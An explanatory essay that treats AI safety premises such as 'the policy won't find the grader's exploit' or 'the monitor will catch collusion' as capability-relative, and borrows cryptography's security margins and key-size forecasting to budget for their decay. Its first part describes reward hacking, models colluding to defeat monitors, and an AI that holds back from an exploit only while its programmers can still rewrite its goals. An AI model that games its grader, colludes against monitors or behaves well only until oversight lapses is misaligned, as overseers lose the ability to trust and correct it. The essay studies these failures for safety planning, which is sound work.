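# Safety premises that hold only against weaker optimizers, and how to budget for their decay

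## What makes a safety premise depend on capability?

A safety argument for an AI system goes from premises about the system and its safeguards to the conclusion that people can train or deploy it without serious harm. Some of those premises are true only while the system is weak. For example, the premise that the policy cannot find the grader's exploit may hold for this year's model and fail for next year's, even though the grader hasn't changed. The premise that the monitor would catch collusion can fail in the same way. Cryptographers have worked with such premises for decades. They state how strong an attacker they assume, leave a margin for surprises, and plan to replace a cipher before attackers can break it. How far AI developers can copy them depends on what makes such a premise true.

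An optimizer is any process, such as a training run, a human attacker or a trained policy, that searches for what scores well on some measure. It doesn't need a mind or intentions. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, by which a system picks its actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes optimizing as a search that tends to move towards higher-scoring policies, whether or not it reaches the best one.

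A grader assigns the score. It can be a suite of software tests, a human rater, or a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings. A monitor is a person or model that inspects another model's outputs, reasoning or actions for misbehaviour. Models collude when they coordinate to hide something even though they are supposed to act separately or check one another. An exploit is a way to score well, or to get past a safeguard, without doing what the designers intended. Skalse and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, and an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of building its own oscillator.

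A premise of a safety argument is capability-relative if it is true for optimizers below some level of capability and false above it. That level is the premise's breaking point. The premise's margin is the distance between its breaking point and the capability of the strongest optimizer it must now hold against.

### Four claims about an exploit

A developer who trusts a grader may believe any of four things about it, and it matters which.

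The boldest premise is that no exploit exists. Skalse and colleagues define this precisely by comparing a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what the grader measures. The pair is hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, yet the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

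Under that definition, whether an exploit exists depends on which policies are available to the optimizer, not on how well it searches them. If the same robot has a battery that lasts for only one room, the attic-only proxy becomes unhackable, because the robot can no longer switch to a policy that scores higher but serves the owner worse. A bigger battery brings the exploit back. Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, makes the same point with an AI built to produce smiles. When the AI has few options, it can make people smile only by doing its work well, but with more options it can tickle them or give them heroin.

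The claim that a proxy is unhackable almost never holds for rich sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy or the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. On a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy outside these two trivial cases always exists, given a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) had to add to the original theorem. The newer paper studies agents that plan inside a learned model of their surroundings, for which even the finite-set guarantee fails. It gives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of the guarantee holds. An agent may or may not go wrong past that horizon, so the horizon is a lower bound on the breaking point, and a designer can calculate this bound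 in advance.

A much weaker claim is that an exploit exists but the optimizer will not find it. Most trust in learned graders has to rest on this claim, since Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards "almost certainly hackable". They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that in practice, as of 2022, people had usually managed to avoid hacking with some care. The claim depends on capability because it holds only while the optimizer's search is too limited to find the exploit. It can also fail abruptly. In one case that Skalse and colleagues cite, better optimization of a simulated running robot produced a cartwheel so effective that it broke the simulator. In others, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

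Or the developer may accept that the optimizer will find the exploit, and expect a monitor to catch its use. The premise then depends on the capability gap, which is the difference in capability between an optimizer and the grader or monitor that checks it. Here, that means the policy's skill at hiding compared with the monitor's skill at noticing. The premise about collusion also depends on this gap. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* says that people who propose to control AIs by setting them against each other seldom work through how the AIs could cooperate to defeat the scheme, and just imagine them giving up. The criticism is fair, but it concerns superintelligences and doesn't indicate at what lower level of capability the premise might start to fail.

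The last of the four premises is that the system will find the exploit but not use it. Whether this depends on capability depends on why the system holds back. In the smiles example, the AI learns that heroin would raise its score but that its programmers would respond by rewriting its goals, so it behaves well and waits. It holds back only while the programmers can still step in, so the premise depends on capability as much as the others do. If a system has no wish to use the exploit, the premise doesn't depend on capability in this way, which is why some designers ask whether an AI would still be harmless if it were omnipotent. While a system is weak, an outside observer can't tell which reason explains its restraint.

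### Why a disk is different

An engineer who stores data on two disks also relies on premises. If each disk has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in ten thousand. That figure may be wrong, and the disks may share a bad power supply, but no process is searching for conditions that make both fail together. Running a more capable program on the computer does not change the failure rate.

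An exploit may need two unlikely conditions that would rarely coincide by chance, but an optimizer that gains from the coincidence will look for it. Arbital illustrates this by contrasting a bridge builder, who has to find one design that stands up, with a security engineer, who has to find a design that defeats every attack opponents "can cognitively access". Whether a design is secure therefore depends on how capable the opponents are. RSA encryption, for example, is safe only against attackers who cannot factor very large numbers.

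A premise about a physical fact depends on capability when some search would score better if the fact were otherwise, or if the designers had overlooked it. Whether the premise concerns nature or software does not settle this. Stray radio signals from a nearby computer are background noise to almost everyone, but the evolved circuit used them because the evolutionary search rewarded oscillation and the signals supplied it. No adversary was involved, though whether this kind of optimizer should count as one is a separate dispute.

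Suppose a grader has a flaw that weaker policies miss and a stronger policy later finds. The grader has not changed, so the claim that no policy could find the flaw was false from the start. Only the narrower claim, that policies up to a certain strength do not find it, was true, and it took a more capable policy to reveal the difference. The term "breaking point" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that a true premise became false.

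For the same reason, a good record is weak evidence about how a stronger system will behave. Arbital compares the record to balls drawn from a barrel. The draws support statistical conclusions about that barrel, but the stronger system is like a different barrel.

### A toy search

Suppose that each attempt by a policy finds the exploit with chance p, independently of the other attempts. One attempt misses with chance 1 − p, and N attempts all miss with chance (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

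1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent over ten thousand attempts and 63 per cent over a million. A better policy that raises p a hundredfold also brings the chance to 63 per cent, but in only ten thousand attempts.

| Attempts | p = 1 in 1,000,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
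| 1,000,000 | 63% | practically certain |

Capability increases both the number of attempts, N, and the chance that each one succeeds, p. For small p the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so only the product pN matters. Ten times as many attempts, each ten times as likely to succeed, have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in either N or p alone. If the developer accepts a 1 per cent chance, the premise breaks when pN reaches about 0.01. A policy that makes a thousand attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, leaves a margin of a factor of ten. A successor that makes the same number of attempts uses up that margin if each is ten times as likely to succeed.

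Measurements show something like this trade. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had language models try the same problems repeatedly, and plotted the share solved at least once against the number of tries. Models from the same family gave S-shaped curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways from one another. The toy formula does the same on a logarithmic axis, where a hundredfold rise in p shifts the curve by two powers of ten. A weaker model can match a stronger one by making some multiple of the stronger model's attempts.

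Testing can miss an exploit that an optimizer making many more attempts would find. If each attempt has a probability p of one in a million of finding the exploit, a test of ten thousand attempts will find nothing 99 times in 100. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, a clean result rules out only values of p above about three in ten thousand. If p were three in ten thousand, a million attempts would almost certainly find the exploit. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) discusses failures that are too rare for random sampling to detect but can become much more likely when the inputs change. It argues that examining a model's internals is a more promising way to estimate the probability of these failures than sampling its outputs.

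The toy model has one value of p, but real systems have many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives every query its own chance of drawing out a forbidden answer, so the total risk is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). Most of that risk often comes from the few worst queries, so the method fits a curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extends it to larger numbers of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is better than counting failures in a test that shows none. But the method assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and the misuse experiments left out attackers who adapt, so the forecast covers a larger N but not a rise in p.

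Differences in how easily graders can be exploited can also make a set of graders look sounder than it is. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the toy model. The average across many problems improves much more slowly because a few very hard ones hold it back. A developer might have a hundred graders, fifty with an exploit that each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding, and fifty with an exploit where the chance is one in ten million. Ten thousand attempts on each grader will defeat practically all of the weaker fifty and, most likely, none of the others. The number of defeated graders will then hardly rise for a long time, but this plateau doesn't prove that the remaining fifty are sound, since all of them still have an exploit.

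The assumption that attempts are independent overstates the safeguard's strength the most. If an exploit requires twenty correct yes-or-no choices, blind guessing succeeds about once in a million tries. But if the score rises a little with each correct choice, an optimizer can change one choice at a time, keep whatever helps, and finish in about twenty attempts. Arbital describes the equivalent attack on a password check that compares the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so the delay before the refusal reveals how much of the guess was right. Training a policy against a score is also a search with feedback, so an estimate of p from random sampling can be far too low for it.

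### Up, down and relative

Premises that involve capability don't all fail in the same direction. In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant (2018) asks whether a proposed AI design keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when capabilities change, and he distinguishes three kinds of change.

Robustness to scaling up means that the design does not rely on the AI being too weak to do something. "Robustness to Scale" gives the example of a system restricted so that the best way to do the rewarded thing also has a side effect that the designers like. A coding model rewarded for passing tests that it may not edit would fit this description, with working code as the side effect. While the model is weak, it can pass only by writing working code. When scaled up, it finds a way around the restriction and can pass without writing working code.

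Scaling down is the reverse case, in which the design relies on the AI being strong enough. Garrabrant imagines a system that predicts what humans would approve of and acts on the prediction. With perfect predictions, it does only what the predicted humans would accept. With imperfect ones, the errors can compound as the system combines many predicted humans. For example, if each step is right 99 times in 100 and the errors are independent, a chain of a hundred steps is entirely right only 37 per cent of the time. A premise of this type holds only above some level of capability, so progress makes it safer, whereas a capability-relative premise holds only below some level. A premise that relies on a monitor is of this type if it fails when the monitor is too weak to follow the code it reviews. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, admits to recognizing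 the value of this kind of robustness only late, although the value of robustness to scaling up had seemed obvious.

A design is robust to relative scale if it does not need its parts to be about equally strong. Garrabrant's example is an AI in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If only the first part gets stronger, it may find plans that exploit the second's weaknesses. The same can happen between a policy and the grader or monitor that checks it.

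This last kind drew the most doubt. In a comment on *Robustness to Scale*, Adam Shimi saw no general reason to expect the parts to differ much in power, especially when the same training method produces both. Another commenter thought that developers could often measure the relative strength of the parts, and would need to assume little more than that one more small step of training does not make a model much better. The reply was that the two sides of a game can call for different skills, and that training may improve one side faster than the other. The reply is more convincing for graders and monitors, because finding a flaw and noticing that someone has exploited it are different tasks, and a model can improve at them at different speeds. Measurement can still show which side is ahead at a given moment.

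Garrabrant becomes "very worried" about plans that lack robustness to scale because he expects capabilities to rise a great deal, and quickly. He concedes that this robustness is very hard to get and that people may have to depend on systems without it. In that case, he writes, they should at least know they are doing so and be careful not to push those systems too far. To follow this advice, they need an estimate of how far a system can safely be pushed.

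## How does cryptography state the attacker it assumes?

Cryptographers get an estimate of this kind by first specifying the attacker. An attacker model states explicitly what an attacker may know, access and compute, and a claim that a cipher is safe means little without one. The usual models assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key. In the chosen-plaintext model, the attacker can also choose messages and see their encryptions under the unknown key. Hardly any real attacker has that much access, but a cipher that withstands this attacker also withstands one with less access. The attacker's computing power is harder to specify because it keeps growing.

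### With and without a limit on computation

A one-time pad is secure no matter how much computing power the attacker has. The sender and receiver share a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit wherever the key bit is 1. An attacker who intercepts a 0 can't tell whether it was a 0 left alone or a 1 flipped, because the key bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Trying every key on the whole message produces every possible text of that length, including both "attack at noon" and "attack at nine", and the attacker can't tell which one was sent. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security.

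The one-time pad still depends on the premises that the key is random and secret and that the sender never reuses it. An attacker who combines two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and gets the difference between the messages. But a faster computer doesn't make any of these premises false. The drawback is that the key has to be as long as everything the two parties will ever send, and they have to exchange it secretly beforehand.

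Most cryptography therefore provides only computational security, which holds against attackers with limited computing power. AES, the most widely used cipher, can encrypt gigabytes with a 128-bit key. An attacker with unlimited time could try all 2^128 keys and keep the one that yields readable text. The safety of AES is a capability-relative premise, and cryptographers quantify it.

### Time, chance and advantage

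A concrete security claim has the form "no attacker running for time t succeeds with probability greater than ε." For an ideal cipher with a 128-bit key, the best attack is to try keys, and an attacker who tries t of them finds the right one with probability t/2^128. So 2^108 trials give a chance of 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The claim about a real cipher is that nobody can do much better. Trying keys is close to the toy search, with t attempts that each succeed with probability 2^−128, except that the designers can reduce the chance per attempt by lengthening the key.

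Some attackers may only want to distinguish the cipher's output from random bits, not recover the key. Blind guessing is right half the time, and an attacker's advantage is how much better than that the attacker does. Academic standards for how small this advantage must be are strict. In *Too Much Crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2019) imagines an attack on AES that needs 2^100 chosen messages and 2^80 operations to guess right 50.1 per cent of the time, an advantage of 0.1 percentage points. He expects that academic cryptographers would declare AES broken.

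The security level expresses such a claim as one number. A scheme has n bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^n operations. Aumasson notes that Bitcoin miners in 2019 computed about 2^74 hashes every ten minutes, and that at this rate they would need about 2^38 (275 billion) years to perform 2^128 operations. But an attacker with a million processors who needs to break only one of a million 128-bit keys needs about 2^88 steps on each processor, so a careful attacker model also limits how many keys are exposed.

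For a cipher like AES, the key length sets the security level that the designers claim. For public-key schemes, where anyone may encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt, cryptographers choose the key length based on how much work the best known attack would take. RSA needs a key of about 3,072 bits to reach the 128-bit level, because factoring methods are far faster than trying every possible key.

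Much of the theory instead defines security asymptotically. A scheme has a security parameter n, usually the length of its key, and is secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in n has an advantage that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. The defender can respond to faster computers by raising n. But the definition covers a whole family of schemes and gives no figure for any particular key length. An attack that takes 2^(n/2) operations, where the best previous one took 2^n, may leave the scheme asymptotically secure but lower its security level at n = 128 from 128 bits to 64.

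Two results from 2026 show how much asymptotic and concrete security claims can differ. The AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering for use against quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), recovering a key from the smallest version takes 2^38 operations, down from 2^64. For a larger version designed to provide 128 bits of security, Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) gives at most 108 bits and speculatively as few as 81. The attack still takes exponential time, so an asymptotic claim would still hold.

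In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind two new standards for protection against quantum computers. These problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to the company's statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses, and it is dramatically slower at real sizes. Independent researchers interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The attack is no reason to lower the security level assigned to any key in use, but Anthropic said that the result lowered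 its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which both standards rely. That seems fair, because an asymptotic result can hint that the problem has structure that someone may later use better.

### One assumption that anyone can attack

A reduction is a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some well-studied problem. The designer therefore doesn't need to list every trick an attacker might try, which would be impossible.

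RSA and factoring illustrate what such a proof has to establish. The receiver multiplies two large primes and publishes the product n together with an exponent e. To encrypt a number, the sender raises it to the power e, divides by n and keeps the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 11 and e is 3, then n is 33 and the message 4 becomes 31, the remainder when 4^3 = 64 is divided by 33. Because the receiver knows the primes, they can compute a second exponent, here 7, that reverses the encryption. Dividing 31^7 by 33 leaves the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can also compute the 7.

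Anyone who can factor n can break RSA. A proof that RSA is as hard to break as factoring would have to show the converse, that anyone who can break RSA can factor n, and nobody has proved that. There could be a way to undo the encryption without finding the primes. Designers therefore assume directly that undoing it is hard, and prove larger schemes secure by reduction to that assumption. Cryptographers have proved that breaking the Rabin signature scheme, a close relative of RSA, is as hard as factoring.

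The proof shows how to use any program that breaks the scheme to solve the hard problem. The procedure is to encode an instance of the problem as what looks like an ordinary public key and messages, run the program on them, and convert the output into a solution. If nobody can solve the problem in a given time, no such program exists, whatever method it might use.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the recipe's overhead. If the recipe has to run the attacking program 2^20 times to get one solution, and the problem takes 2^128 operations, then each run of the attack must take at least 2^108 operations. The proof supports 108 bits of security for the scheme, even though the underlying problem has 128. A fixed overhead like this doesn't affect an asymptotic proof, but anyone choosing a key length has to account for it.

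Nobody has proved unconditionally that any problem useful for cryptography is hard, so the underlying assumption remains unproven. It is still useful because it is public and named, and anyone can try to refute it. A refutation is often easy to check, as when someone verifies a factorization by multiplying the factors. HAWK's designers had published a deliberately weakened instance as a challenge, and Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the attack code on it for a few hours and see whether it recovers keys.

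A reduction covers only attacks that fit the attacker model, so it doesn't rule out an attacker who times a password check or steals a key from a laptop. Schemes that depend on the same problem also fail together if that problem turns out to be easy. Cryptography Engineering says that only a handful of problems have the structure public-key schemes need, and that too few people have studied even the older ones for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

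### Rounds in reserve

Ciphers like AES have no reduction of this sort, and Aumasson concedes that nobody can prove that attacks on them won't get substantially better. Their designers rely on repetition. AES repeats a simple scrambling operation, and each repetition, called a round, makes the link between input and output harder to untangle. AES-128, which uses a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds, and the cipher's margin is the number of rounds it has beyond those the best known attack reaches.

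*6 years after too much crypto* (2025) updates Aumasson's survey of attacks on several designs to November 2025. Besides AES, the designs include ChaCha20, which stretches a short key into a long stream used as a one-time pad would be, and SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. One way to attack a fingerprint function is to find a collision, which is two inputs with the same fingerprint.

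| Design | Rounds specified | Rounds broken in practice | Rounds attacked on paper | Rounds Aumasson proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| ChaCha20 | 20 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 5 | 18, with a 2^1024 distinguisher | 10 |

The two middle columns differ because academics call any method an attack if it takes fewer operations than the generic one, such as trying every key, even if nobody could carry it out. The 18-round result on SHA-3 takes 2^1024 operations and only distinguishes the function's internal permutation from a random one. Although it doesn't find collisions, it led the designers to raise the number of rounds from 18 to 24. SHA-3 therefore has a margin of six rounds against that attack, compared with nineteen against practical collisions.

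Even the full ten rounds of AES-128 are broken in this academic sense. One attack needs 2^126.2 operations, about 3.5 times fewer than trying every key, but it also needs 2^88 message-ciphertext pairs. Aumasson judges that it would be harder to carry out in practice than brute force, so the table omits it.

He proposes plainer labels. A cipher is "broken" if someone could realistically carry out an attack on it now or soon, for example a key recovery in 2^80 operations. It is "wounded" if the attack takes around 2^100 operations and further improvements could make it practical. A 256-bit cipher with an attack that takes 2^220 operations is "attacked", and nobody needs to do anything.

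His illustration of how harmless 2^100 is contains a slip. He imagines ten billion processor cores, each trying ten billion keys a second, and says they would need more than twelve thousand years for a one-in-a-million chance of success. That chance takes 2^80 operations, which at 10^20 a second last about twelve thousand seconds, or a little over three hours. By his own Bitcoin figures, such a machine would be only about three times as fast as the mining network of 2019. It would still need some 400 years for the full 2^100, but "wounded" is the right word for a cipher that can be broken with that much work.

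The number of rounds an attack reaches is a coarse measure of a cipher's security margin, as the latest AES result shows. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, describe an attack that Anthropic's model developed from one published in 2013. The new attack removes the need to guess one of nine key bytes. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) puts the work at between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, down from 2^99. The work has dropped by a factor of 200 to 800, but the margin in rounds is unchanged because the attack still reaches seven rounds.

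The attack also still needs 2^105 chosen messages, which would take roughly 20 trillion years to transmit at a terabyte a second, so nobody can run it in full. The researchers tested the pieces separately. Anthropic reports that two people spent nearly a month gaining confidence in an idea the model had produced in a week.

### How much margin is enough?

In *Another New AES Attack* (2009), the security expert Bruce Schneier called for AES to use more rounds. The attack in the title was on AES-256, which has a 256-bit key and 14 rounds. It used related keys, meaning that the attacker gets encryptions under several keys that differ in a known way. A 2000 paper that Schneier co-wrote attacked nine rounds in this model with 2^224 operations. By 2009, attacking nine rounds took 2^39 operations, which an ordinary computer can manage. Another attack reached 11 rounds with 2^70 operations.

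He concluded that if attackers can break n rounds, the designer should specify two or three times n, and suggested 16 rounds for AES-128 and 28 for AES-256. He saw no reason to scrap AES. In the same post he called AES-128's margin more than enough for the foreseeable future, so the extra rounds were meant for surprises after that. When another attack appeared two years later, he repeated the advice in *New Attack on AES* (2011).

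Aumasson thinks margins are mostly too generous. He accepts that designers should start with many rounds, since their own failure to break a new cipher is poor evidence that others will fail. But the number of rounds then stays the same even after decades of attacks have made little progress, partly because the people competent to question it have no incentive to promote faster cryptography. Every round takes time and energy. Cutting ChaCha20 to eight rounds would make it 2.5 times as fast, and cutting SHA-3 to ten would make it 2.4 times as fast. He adds that real attackers usually get in through faulty software or badly kept keys, which more rounds don't fix.

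*Too Much Crypto explained*, which Aumasson edited from a language model's draft, compares oversized margins to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers. The comparison illustrates the wasted resources well but the risk less well, because attackers, unlike traffic, look for the weakest point.

Aumasson's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2019 he expected attacks on modern ciphers to level off, and on AES they mostly have. For ChaCha, his evidence was that eleven years of work had reduced the complexity of the seven-round attack only from 2^248 to 2^235. By November 2025, he reports, it had fallen to 2^148, and the six-round attack had gone from 2^127 to 2^57. He still counts his eight-round proposal as having passed the test, since nobody has published an attack on eight rounds. But the proposal's thin margin was supposed to be justified by attacks levelling off,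 and on ChaCha they did not. Daniel Bernstein, who designed ChaCha20, considers eight rounds too risky.

AI models have since produced evidence for both sides. Aumasson suggests that the attack Anthropic's model found on AES may matter less than its failure to find a stronger one. That failure rules out only the attacks that a search of that size, which cost about $100,000, would have found. Anthropic also describes preliminary work on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^86 operations, while the model's attack takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The company hasn't yet published the details, but an attack that can be run in practice is easy to check. LEA has had much less scrutiny than AES, so a long period without better attacks on it may only have meant that few people were trying.

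IT Masters Mag's *Meta analiza AEGIS-128L con AI sin romper su cifrado* reports that Meta's AI models could distinguish four rounds of AEGIS-128L, a ten-round cipher built from parts of AES, from random output. The best published result had reached two rounds. All 17 strategies against the full cipher failed. In both LEA and AEGIS, the models made large gains against shortened versions, but the remaining rounds kept those gains from extending to the full cipher, which is why Schneier wanted extra rounds.

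A design with few rounds can also fall short of its claimed security. Kravatte is a function built from the same core as SHA-3. Its designers deliberately cut the rounds in the first version to six in some places and four in others, and claimed 128 bits of security. Aumasson lists three attacks on it, one of which needs no more than about 2^65 of time, memory or data. He doubts that the attacks amount to a real break, but the 128-bit claim was wrong.

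Schneier's rule and Aumasson's proposals are sometimes closer than the argument suggests. Attackers can break five rounds of SHA-3 in practice, and doubling that gives ten, the number Aumasson wants. For AES the rule requires at least 14 rounds, but Aumasson now admits that removing one of the current ten would bring no meaningful gain, because hardware already runs AES so fast. The real disagreement is over ChaCha, where Aumasson's proposal would make the cipher much faster but leave it only one round above the best attack.

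The margin a designer needs also depends on how hard the cipher would be to change later. Schneier wanted at least 16 rounds for AES-128 because he didn't want to keep revising the standard. Someone who can replace a cipher within weeks can accept a smaller margin than someone whose cipher is built into millions of devices.

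## How do cryptographers plan for stronger attackers?

A designer who has chosen a margin still has to work out how many years it will last. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) offered firms a method for choosing cautious key sizes for the next 20 to 30 years. Lenstra and Verheul complained that it was often hard to tell what premises, "other than marketability", lay behind others' recommendations. They state their own premises explicitly, so a reader who disputes one can change it and recalculate.

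### Turning years into bits

The user first decides how long the data has to stay secret. A hospital that encrypts a record in 2026 and must keep it confidential for twenty years needs a key that will withstand the attackers of 2046.

The next input is a margin, which the user sets by naming the last year in which they were willing to trust DES, a US standard cipher from 1977 with a 56-bit key. The default is 1982, because DES was due for review every five years. Finding a DES key by trial takes about 1,100 years on one desktop computer of 1999, and anyone who trusted DES in 1982 accepted that this much work was out of attackers' reach at the time. The rest of the model calculates how much work would be equally out of reach in a later year. Lenstra and Verheul also considered requiring a key a million times harder to break than the largest one publicly broken, but rejected this because the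 factor is arbitrary and secret work is probably years ahead of published breaks.

That depends on how fast attackers' resources grow. The default assumptions are that a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, roughly as US gross national product had since 1975.

The last input is progress in cryptanalysis. For symmetric ciphers such as DES and AES, in which sender and receiver share a key, the default is no progress. Lenstra and Verheul chose this default because they assume that users will promptly switch to another cipher if someone finds an attack faster than trying every key.

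With these defaults, the required key length in bits is

56 + (year − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10).

Each extra key bit doubles the attacker's work. If computing power doubles every 18 months, attackers gain 12/18 of a doubling each year, and growing budgets add another tenth of a doubling. The key therefore has to grow by about 0.77 bits a year, or one bit every 16 months. The full formula also subtracts log2(v) for a cipher that is v times slower than DES, because each trial takes the attacker longer.

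The 18 years from 1982 to 2000 add 13.8 bits to DES's 56, giving 69.8, or 70 bits after rounding up. The same calculation for 2026 gives 89.7, or 90 bits. A 128-bit key has 72 bits more than DES. At 0.77 bits a year, attackers need 94 years from 1982 to catch up, so the key expires around 2076. Lenstra and Verheul's own table stops at 2050.

| Protect the data until | Symmetric key (bits) | RSA key (bits) |
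|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 56 | 417 |
| 2000 | 70 | 952 |
| 2026 | 90 | 2,236 |
| 2050 | 109 | 4,047 |

RSA keys have to grow much faster, partly because factoring methods keep improving. Over the previous 25 years, better algorithms had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware, so in the model, better algorithms halve the work of breaking RSA every 18 months. Under these default assumptions, the common 2,048-bit key has been too short since 2023.

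A different choice of margin shifts every date by the same amount. Someone who trusted DES until 1995 can subtract about ten bits throughout, which is equivalent to 13 years. An error in the assumed growth rate shifts dates more the further ahead the user plans. If computing per dollar doubles only every 36 months, 128 bits last until about 2148, but if it doubles every 12 months, they last until around 2047.

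### How DES wore out

DES is a clean test of the hardware part of the model because, when Lenstra and Verheul wrote, nobody had published an attack substantially faster than trying every key, but the price of trying them all had fallen. Cryptographers had designed special machines to search for keys since the 1970s, and Lenstra and Verheul checked whether the 18-month rule could have predicted the later machines from the one proposed in 1980.

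| Year | Machine | Cost | Time to find a key | Time predicted from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Design on paper | $50 million | 2 days | (starting point) |
| 1993 | Michael Wiener's detailed design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 1998 | Working machine | $130,000 | 112 hours | 4.6 hours |

The calculation for 1993 starts with a machine that costs a fiftieth as much and so takes fifty times as long, or 100 days. Hardware speed doubles 8.7 times in thirteen years, which makes the machine about 400 times faster and cuts the 100 days to six hours. Wiener's design was faster than that by less than a factor of two, which is equivalent to less than one bit of key length.

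The 1998 machine was 24 times slower than the rule predicts, an error of more than four bits. Lenstra and Verheul report the cryptographer Paul Kocher's explanation that the project was so small that every doubling of its budget would have quadrupled its speed. Early estimates were no more precise. The first proposal, in 1977, was for a $20 million machine that would find a key in 12 hours. The 1980 figures corrected that estimate, raising the product of cost and time tenfold. Even when decay is smooth, then, a planner should expect to be wrong by several bits, which justifies a margin.

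The public record can also lag behind what attackers can do. After Wiener presented his design at a conference, someone praised it and offered him a similar machine that was already five years old for 85 per cent of the price. Lenstra and Verheul tell this as an entertaining story, and it illustrates why they never treat the absence of a published break as evidence of safety. The first public recovery of a DES key by brute force came in 1997, after a search across the internet that took about four months.

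The model's standard for "out of reach" is modest, at 85 bits for 2019. At that year's Bitcoin mining rate, 2^85 operations would have taken two weeks. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that a machine able to complete the attack in one day in 2019 would cost at least about $518 million. Their defaults are meant to protect commercial secrets from commercial attackers, and they did not claim that these would stop a rich government.

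### When someone has a better idea

SHA-1, a fingerprint function from the 1990s, produces 160-bit fingerprints, and finding a collision by chance takes about 2^80 operations. By Lenstra and Verheul's method, that is adequate until 2013. In February 2005, the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed only about 2^69 operations, a level that had stopped being adequate in 1998 by the same method. Their attack removed eleven bits of security at once, which attackers' growing resources alone would have taken 14 years to do.

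SHA-1's users still had time to react, because 2^69 operations took a great deal of computing. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first actual collision, between two PDF files, after about 2^63 operations. The original safety margin had given users twelve years to stop using SHA-1.

Users of knapsack encryption had no such interval. In the scheme that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978, the sender encrypts a message by adding up numbers from a public list. With the list 3, 20, 26, 21, the message 1011 becomes 3 + 26 + 21 = 50. Finding which numbers in a long list add up to a given total is hard in general. But the receiver built this list from an easy one, 2, 3, 7, 14, in which each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. The receiver disguised the easy list by multiplying each number by 17, dividing by 31 and keeping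 the remainder. To decrypt, the receiver multiplies 50 by 11, divides by 31 and gets the remainder 23, which can only be 14 + 7 + 2.

In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise using only the public list. Making the list longer was no defence, because the running time of his method grew only polynomially with the list's length.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key that was designed to withstand quantum computers, was broken in much the same way forty years later. In July 2022, NIST kept it as a candidate for standardization. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key from the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The designers had intended that version to be about as hard to break as AES-128. An hour on one core is roughly 2^43 processor cycles, so the scheme fell some 85 bits short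 of its target, which is equivalent to more than a century of decay at the model's rate. The attack also broke the largest version within a day. It combined a theorem from 1997 with extra curve points that the two parties have to publish, so its main ingredients had been public for years.

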